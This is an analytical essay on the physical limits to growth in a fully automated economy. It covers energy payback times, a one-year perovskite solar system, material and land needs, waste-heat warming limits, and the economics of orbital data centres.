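These figures assume today's production methods, which companies chose because labour was expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later considers how those methods could change. Factories without people need no offices or payroll departments, and they can use cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Some could return to older methods. A steel mill in 1947 employed more workers than a modern one but used less equipment per tonne of steel, which is an advantage when labour costs almost nothing. With such changes, Binder estimates a maximum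 growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

### Why energy is the tightest sector

Binder also calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The table compares today's energy supply with an all-electric economy powered by today's large solar farms.

| | Today's energy supply | All-electric, solar |
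|---|---|---|
| Payback, oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Payback, electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Payback, machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Payback, iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Payback, computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

Energy production has the longest payback time in both cases, but the gap is much larger with solar power. A solar farm needs nearly all of its energy investment before it produces anything, then returns it over decades. At a continuous growth rate of 0.48 a year, the economy doubles every 1.4 years and grows about 62% a year.

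The figure of 0.48 changes fairly little across present kinds of power plant. The first part of the series tests other designs at the costs expected in 2030 and gets 0.45 for solar farms with four hours of batteries and 0.50 for nuclear power. Four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory running all night, though, so a reliable solar grid would probably grow more slowly.

The 0.48 figure already leaves out offices and other equipment that only human staff need. An economy that gave up fossil fuels could therefore reach the faster rates of 1 to 2 a year only if its power plants took much less energy to build.

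### How payback time limits growth

The limit follows from counting energy in and energy out. Suppose the power system produces an average power *P*, and each extra watt of average output takes *T* joules to build. Adding capacity at a rate of d*P*/d*t* watts per second then uses *T* × d*P*/d*t* joules per second. The system can't spend more energy than it produces, so

*T × dP/dt ≤ P*

and, dividing both sides by *T* × *P*,

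*growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ T*

A joule per watt is a second, so *T* is a length of time. Called the energy payback time, it is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. The doubling time is at least 0.69 × *T*.

With a payback of 1.57 years, the power system can grow at no more than 0.64 a year, so it needs at least 1.1 years to double. The whole economy grows more slowly, at 0.48 a year, because other industries also need energy and equipment.

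The limit assumes that all the electricity goes into building more power plants. If only a quarter did, the maximum rate would fall to 0.16 a year and the doubling time would rise to more than four years. The share of electricity used this way is the most important thing to check in any claim of rapid growth based on payback times.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar power has doubled about every two years in the past, a growth rate of 0.35 a year. But manufacturers made the panels with electricity from the existing grid, much of it from coal. Since a panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it, growth at that rate takes energy equal to roughly 35% of what the panels produce. Hardly anyone noticed this while solar was a small part of the world's supply, but an economy that ran on solar alone would have to set that energy aside to make new panels.

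### A solar system built to last one year

A solar panel today takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, mainly because manufacturers build it to survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubled every few months, a panel's later years would matter very little, since by then its output would be a tiny fraction of the total. Binder therefore designed a system that lasts only one year and takes as little energy as possible to make, using the AI model Claude to work out many of the details.

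The panel is a thin plastic film that machines would roll out on the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site, average sunlight over day and night is about 200 watts per square metre. The panel turns 25% of it into electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. Making a square metre takes 4.08 megajoules, so the panel's payback is

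*4,080,000 joules ÷ 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours*

Wires, converters and batteries considerably increase the time a solar power system takes to generate the energy used to build it. Aluminium lines carry the power to factories, and iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, supply it at night. A system that sends power 1,000 kilometres and includes storage takes 10.4 days. The panels account for only about a sixth of the energy used to build it, while cables, converters and towers account for nearly two-thirds. Moving the factories closer to the panels would therefore shorten this time more than improving the panels would.

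A panel that lasts only a year can still return far more energy than it took to make. With an energy payback time of 10.4 days, the system returns 35 times the energy that went into it, compared with 25 times for a panel that has a payback time of one year and lasts 25 years.

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. An aluminium smelter normally spreads that energy over decades of output, but in an economy that doubles in weeks, most smelters are only weeks old. The faster the growth, the more energy the factories add to each watt of new capacity. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, Binder estimates

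*payback in days = 10.4 + 154 × r*

where *r* is the growth rate per day. At the maximum rate, *r* times the payback equals 1, so

*154r² + 10.4r = 1*

The solution is *r* = 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Waiting for materials and for factories to start up raises the doubling time to 16 days. The table gives the results for all four designs.

| Design | Payback without factories | Minimum doubling time with factories | Same, with delays |
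|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Even with up to 12 days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, the minimum doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the last design would double in 32 days before counting any delays.

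Nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts may not work as hoped. The best perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but no company makes them on a large scale. Moisture damages perovskites, so the design relies on coatings about a thousandth of a millimetre thick to keep the cells dry for a year. A key catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

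Even if every part of the 1,000-kilometre system took ten times as much energy to make, the same equation would give a doubling time of 81 days, before delays, which is still much faster than the rest of the economy could grow. When Binder makes energy free in the model based on present production methods, the economy's maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling every five and a half months, because machine tools and steel become the main constraint. Demand would therefore limit the growth of a power system that could double in two weeks most of the time.

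### Land and materials

At 40 watts per square metre, generating 18 TW takes about 450,000 square kilometres of solar panels, roughly the area of Sweden. Generating 100 TW takes 2.5 million square kilometres, slightly more than Algeria. One petawatt takes 25 million, about the area of North America, and 6 PW would take all the land on Earth. Losses from storing power for the night and sending it 1,000 kilometres raise these areas by about half. Covering all land would also yield less than 6 PW because the calculation assumes sunny sites everywhere, including Greenland and Siberia.

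The next table gives the materials in millions of tonnes. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably today. Resources also include known deposits that are too poor or too expensive to mine now.

| Material | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
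| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | – |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | – |

Enough material for 18 TW looks easy to find. The copper required, for instance, equals about eight months of mining at the present rate. At 100 TW, the perovskite layers would need more iodine and caesium than reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder thinks other designs could do without caesium.

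At 1 PW, the system needs about twice the world's reserves of tin and nickel and nearly all its copper reserves. At 6 PW, it needs more than three times the copper in the table's last column. Binder cites estimates of 5 to 6 billion tonnes of copper including undiscovered deposits, which would be just about enough, but much of that ore would be very low-grade.

The table also covers only one set of equipment, which lasts a year. In a system that had stopped growing at 1 PW, operators would have to replace 884 million tonnes of copper every year. If recycling lost 5% of it, they would need 44 million tonnes of new copper annually, almost twice what the world mines now. Operators of a mature system would probably switch to panels that last longer.

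### From 18 TW to 1 PW

If power use grows in step with the economy at 0.48 a year, the time from 18 TW to 1 PW is

*ln(1,000 ÷ 18) ÷ 0.48 = 4.02 ÷ 0.48 = 8.4 years*

Using one petawatt continuously for a year would consume about 31,500 EJ, nearly 50 times the world's present primary energy use. That much heat could noticeably warm the planet.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | 18 TW to 100 TW | 18 TW to 1 PW | 18 TW to 6 PW |
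|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's solar farms, half of output reinvested | 0.24 | 7 years | 17 years | 24 years |
| Today's solar farms, all output reinvested | 0.48 | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| Energy no longer a constraint, present methods elsewhere | 1.5 | 1.1 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| One-year solar system by itself (1,000 km, storage) | 16 | 39 days | 92 days | 133 days |

The last row shows only what the energy balance of the power system would allow. It isn't a plausible path for the economy.

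The time needed also depends on the starting point. Eighteen terawatts is close to the world's total primary energy use. An economy that started with only today's electricity, 3.3 TW, would need about 12 years to reach 1 PW at a growth rate of 0.48 a year.

The economy would also need time to reorganise. Today's industry makes few of the machine tools that fast growth requires, so it would first have to make more of them. Binder models this change industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery output doubles within months. Of the key industries, electricity and other utilities take longest to double, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand. If half of output goes into investment and new equipment takes six months to start working, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3.

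At a steady growth rate of 0.48 a year, those two doublings would take 2.9 years. The reorganisation therefore adds nearly four years, so energy use would take about 12 years from full automation to grow from 18 TW to 1 PW. Replacing fossil fuels at the same time would probably lengthen this, because the transition model assumes that today's energy sources stay in use.

### Chips, buyers and permits

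One reader of Binder's series thought that chip production might be the bottleneck, because chip factories take years to build and depend on very specialised machines. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that companies could make up for long delays by building more factories at once. He conceded that the tables might not show a bottleneck within a larger industry, and that much higher computing costs could slow growth considerably for a while.

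The objection is strongest for the first few years. Memory chips are already scarce, and more spending alone hasn't quickly ended the shortage. An input-output table records how much a chip factory spends on equipment, but not whether the equipment maker can double its own production. After several doublings, companies would have had more time to expand the whole supply chain, so Binder's argument would be more convincing.

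Ordinary wants could keep the economy growing for at least three doublings, although another common doubt is whether people would buy so much when they can use only so many cars and houses. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. With no change in energy intensity, that would use about 180 TW.

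Reaching 1 PW would take a different motive. Binder expects it to come from competition, because a country that reinvests everything soon outproduces one that doesn't. If two equal economies could both grow at 0.80 a year and one reinvested only half its output, the other would be producing about twice as much after two years. In a military rivalry, fear of falling behind could keep both sides building. Without such a rivalry, a rich society might well prefer to stop at several times today's energy use and enjoy its wealth.

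Governments could also ban this growth. Binder accepts that regulation would slow it but thinks a lasting ban is unlikely, because the work would move to whichever country permitted it. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces an interview with Binder, describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation.

That seems too confident for energy. The faster estimates in the series assume that AI eliminates regulatory delays. In a version of the model without the allowance for costlier mining, raising the average delay for structures from six months to two years cuts the growth rate from 0.66 to 0.48. Getting the land would be even harder. A company can move a robot factory to a country with fewer restrictions, but 25 million square kilometres of panels would cover farms, forests and towns in many countries. Voters who reject a single data centre would have much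 stronger reasons to reject these panels.

### Possible growth and likely growth

Binder calculates how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to. Grilo (2026), in a post sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". Grilo is right, and Binder's conclusion is conditional. The series argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, and accepts that they may be right.

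The calculation is still useful because it removes one objection to the scenario, that factories and power plants can't reproduce themselves fast enough. It doesn't estimate how likely robots are to become capable enough, or how likely people are to reinvest most of what the robots make.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect slower growth even with very capable AI. In their model, total output depends on the "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly. Machines may become enormously productive at most jobs, but the jobs they can't do still limit production. Growth eventually explodes in their baseline, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060.

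Binder replies that production could still grow a lot if a few tasks had to be done by humans. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other tasks could move into that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This requires that those workers could learn the job, which may be untrue if the last tasks are the hardest. Even then, at present energy intensity, 20-fold growth would raise energy use from today's 18 TW to 360 TW. Reaching 1 PW would take 55-fold growth, so machines would have to do about 98% of the work.

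## The limits set by heat and sunlight

Even if materials, land and permits never ran short, heat would eventually stop energy use from growing on Earth. Nearly all the energy people use becomes heat. A chip turns its electricity into heat almost at once, and a car's fuel ends up warming the engine, brakes, road and air.

The Earth's surface covers 510 million square kilometres, so today's energy use heats it by an average of

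*20 × 10¹² watts ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre*

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, compare this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. They also give a simple formula for the warming. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, now about 288 kelvin. An extra *Q* watts per square metre therefore warms it by

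*288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^¼ − 1] °C*

This is probably too low, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling carbon dioxide adds nearly 4 watts of heating per square metre, and climate scientists usually expect it to cause about 3 °C of eventual warming. The last column applies that ratio.

| Energy use | Heat per square metre | Compared with greenhouse forcing today | Warming, simple formula | Warming with feedbacks |
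|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (today) | 0.04 W | 1.5% | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 W | 7% | 0.06 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 1 PW | 2 W | 73% | 0.6 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 6 PW | 12 W | 4.4 times | 3.5 °C | 9 °C |

Heat would become a problem sooner in industrial regions. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, from the US atmospheric research organisation UCAR, gives the average heat released by human activity as 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe. If energy use grew 30% a year, the US figure would pass 1.2 watts in a little over four years. Climate simulations cited by Balbi and Lingam found about half a degree of warming in these regions at that level.

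### Why solar power can add less heat

Fossil, nuclear and fusion power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is extra heat. A typical nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, counting the electricity itself. Most sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, so a solar panel adds heat only to the extent that it absorbs light the ground would have reflected.

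The saving depends on how much sunlight the ground under the panels would have reflected. Suppose Binder's panel, which gets 40 watts of electricity from 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, reflects 10% of the light. Bright desert might reflect 30%, so a panel there would absorb an extra 20% of the sunlight, or 40 watts, and add as much heat to the planet as it delivers in electricity. On darker ground that reflects 15%, the extra heat is only 10 watts, a quarter of the electricity.

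Balbi and Lingam calculate that switching to solar reduces the heating to, at best, 30% of the power generated. They assume a perfectly black panel that turns all the light it absorbs into electricity, and acknowledge that real panels would do worse.

Solar power also has a limit. About 173 PW of sunlight reaches the Earth, but Binder's panels would produce only about 6 PW if they covered all the land. If perfectly black panels covered the oceans too, the planet would absorb 43% more sunlight than now and, by the simple formula, warm by about 27 °C.

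### When growth would reach the limits

The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat it released would rival the heat Earth receives from the Sun in less than 200 years. Later estimates give a longer time, presumably because energy use now grows more slowly.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson returned to the question after a climate seminar in 2007, according to Common Dreams (2009). Balbi and Lingam report that his 2008 paper projected about 10 °C of warming in 350 years if energy use followed its recent trend. Their formula gives almost the same date if energy use grows 2% a year.

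*Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022) assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. Starting from 18 TW, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years, and the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water soon afterwards. Murphy meant the calculation to show that such growth can't continue. He expects energy use to peak long before waste heat becomes a serious concern, possibly within decades.

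Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. They use two thresholds: rapid warming of about 6 °C, which might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and warming of about 42 °C, which could cause the planet to lose its liquid water.

The paper's estimate of the highest energy use a planet could survive seems to contain a mistake. Its formula sets the limit where waste heat equals the gap between the strongest and weakest sunlight under which a planet can keep liquid water. For the Sun, that gap is roughly 900 watts per square metre, which gives a limit of about 460 PW. The reported limit works out at only 0.3 to 1 PW, which would warm the Earth by at most 0.6 °C according to the paper's own temperature formula. The calculation probably used sunlight as a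 fraction of its present strength instead of in watts per square metre. Correcting this raises the time to reach the limit at 1% annual growth, counted from 1800, from about 620 years to 1,350.

The mistake matters less for the future, because the world already uses about 30 times as much energy as in 1800. The table starts from 20 TW and applies the much faster growth that transformative AI might bring.

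| Limit | Energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equals today's greenhouse forcing | 1.4 PW | 430 | 180 | 16 | 6 |
| Output of solar panels covering all land | 6 PW | 570 | 250 | 22 | 8 |
| 6 °C of warming | 10 PW | 630 | 270 | 24 | 9 |
| 10 °C of warming, as in Chaisson's paper | 18 PW | 680 | 290 | 26 | 10 |
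| 42 °C of warming | 88 PW | 840 | 360 | 32 | 12 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 173 PW | 910 | 390 | 35 | 13 |
| Boiling point of water, Murphy's formula | 264 PW | 950 | 410 | 36 | 14 |

At 30% growth, limits that seemed centuries away arrive within a working lifetime. The choice of limit then has little effect on the date, because the last limit is nearly 200 times as high as the first but comes only 20 years later. The temperature rows give the date when energy use reaches the level needed to cause the warming. The warming would come later, especially with fast growth, because the oceans heat up slowly.

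The dates also depend on the heat coming from fuels. Solar panels on dark ground would add less heat, but by the second row of the table there would not be enough land for them.

### Whether the economy could keep growing

A limit on energy use would not immediately limit GDP, because spending could shift to services. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025) describes a long debate, often between natural scientists who stress finite resources and economists who stress productivity and substitution.

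Murphy argues that services can't sustain economic growth for long. If the half of the economy that depends on physical resources stops growing while total output grows tenfold each century, its share of output falls to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would become almost free, which Murphy thinks is impossible while people need them and the supply is limited. If output grew 30% a year, each tenfold fall in the physical share would take less than nine years.

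Murphy's argument against endless growth is good, but when growth would end is uncertain. Farming has already become a small part of rich economies without food becoming free. In Murphy's example of a more realistic path, non-physical activity grows to 75% of the economy, a figure he calls arbitrary.

### Moving computers into orbit

Computers in space could use sunlight that misses the Earth and send most of their heat into space. Google and SpaceX are working on this, though mainly to avoid shortages of power and sites on the ground.

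Google's Project Suncatcher is at the experimental stage. Its first satellite, about the size of a fridge, was launched on 1 October 2026 (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*). Google plans a year of experiments (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips but generates only about 1 kW, so it can run one chip at a time for roughly 20 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* (2026). The long-term design has clusters of 81 satellites flying in formation, Alta Grove reports.

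SpaceX's plans are much larger. Its *STARMIND* page describes a satellite, AI1, that would supply its computers with an average of 120 kW, and a planned factory that would start building thousands of them as soon as late 2027. SpaceX announced a newer, 250 kW design in October, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Unveils 250 kW Starlink Gen3 AI Satellites* (2026). Nvidia has adapted its Vera Rubin computing platform for space with SpaceX's help, as Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*.

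On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million of these satellites. SpaceX must start by November 2033 and have a tenth of them in orbit by 2035, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* that the deadline for the whole constellation is November 2040.

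According to the FCC (2026), SpaceX told the regulator that the system was a first step towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. A million AI1 satellites would be a very small step, supplying 120 GW, or about 1,050 TWh a year, slightly more than the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. Supplying 1 PW would take more than eight billion satellites.

### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

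A data centre on the ground passes its heat to air or water. In a vacuum, a satellite can only radiate it away. The power that each side of a flat radiator gives off per square metre is

*emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴*

where *T* is the absolute temperature and emissivity measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect one. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) uses an emissivity of 0.92. At 47 °C (320 kelvin), each side gives off 547 watts per square metre. A 1 GW data centre would then need

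*1,000,000,000 ÷ (2 × 547) ≈ 914,000 square metres*

or 0.91 square kilometres of radiator. At 27 °C it would need 1.2 square kilometres and at 77 °C only 0.64, so chips that tolerate more heat would save a lot of weight. Sunlight and heat from the Earth also warm the radiators, which increases the area needed.

SpaceX's design is consistent with this calculation. Its AI1 satellite has 110 square metres of radiator, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026). Supplying 1 GW takes about 8,300 satellites, which together have 0.92 square kilometres of radiator. Their solar panels would cover about 3 square kilometres if they turned a quarter of the sunlight in orbit into electricity.

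Cooling in orbit is possible. SpaceX claims that it cuts the power needed for cooling tenfold, but this would save little compared with the best sites on the ground, which use only about 7% of their electricity for cooling.

Low orbits don't avoid the heat limit completely, either. From 500 kilometres up, near the bottom of SpaceX's planned range, the Earth fills about 31% of the sky. Up to roughly that share of the satellites' heat could reach the Earth unless operators pointed the radiators away from it. Moving to orbit also helps only with computing. Factories and homes would still release their heat on the ground, and so would any equipment that ran on power beamed down from space.

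### What orbital computing would cost

Most estimates put computing in orbit at about three or four times the cost on the ground. BCG, a consultancy, gives a premium of 2.5 to 3 times and thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to compete on cost. The engineer Andrew McCalip estimated that 1 GW in orbit would cost $42.4 billion, almost three times the cost on the ground, according to Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. Semafor reports that SemiAnalysis puts the current cost at about four times that on the ground but thinks the gap could shrink to 30% within five years.

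Amanda Peterson Corio, who runs energy for Google's data centres, gave a much higher figure of up to 100 times. TechRadar reports that one investor took this to mean $5 trillion per gigawatt. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that the equipment would weigh about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or 40,000 tonnes per gigawatt. At that weight, $5 trillion would be $125,000 a kilogram, and launch prices are already far below that. The figure may be fair for a small experimental satellite, but it seems much too high for mass production.

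Whether orbital data centers could compete on cost depends largely on their weight. *Orbital Data Centers* calculates that if infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 per kilowatt, an orbital system can match it only if building and launching the spacecraft together cost no more than $250 a kilogram. Google's research paper assumed that launch alone would fall below $200 a kilogram within ten years, according to Alta Grove, which would leave about $50 a kilogram for building the spacecraft. SpaceX claims 70 kW per tonne, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. At that weight, the limit for building and launch combined rises to $700 a kilogram.

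Cheap launches depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, though an engine problem cut the mission short (Hill, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*). Satellites must also exchange data quickly enough to train or run large models together, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) treats the links between them as a main constraint.

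Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, expects that around the end of 2028 it will begin launching more computing power each month than companies add on the ground. A year's spending at the 2025 level buys about 10 GW on the ground. Just matching that would take nearly 7,000 AI1 satellites a month, while SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites of all kinds in orbit. SpaceX warned in its share-offering documents that orbital data centres might never be commercially viable.

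According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, it is very unlikely that more than a tenth of new capacity will go into space in the next few years. That seems right on cost alone. Delays on the ground are the best argument for orbit, since a company might pay three times as much for computers it can switch on years earlier. But Corio says that the United States has enough power and that the real obstacles are permits and grid studies, which governments could speed up.

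### How the limits affect forecasts

For the coming decade, physical limits rule out only the most extreme forecasts. In the IEA's Base Case, data centres in 2035 would add about 0.0003 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. If the world's total energy use grew 30% a year for ten years, it would reach about 276 TW and add 0.54 watts per square metre, a fifth of today's greenhouse forcing. Neither is close to a physical limit. If energy use doubled every year, it would pass 20 PW within the decade, more than three times what solar panels covering all the land could supply.

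A forecast that spans several decades needs to include a ceiling on energy use, and the height of that ceiling depends on where the electricity comes from. Suppose governments limited waste heat to 2 watts per square metre, or 1 PW in total. Nuclear plants could then supply about 0.33 PW of electricity. Solar panels on dark ground could supply 4 PW, but they would cover two-thirds of the world's land.
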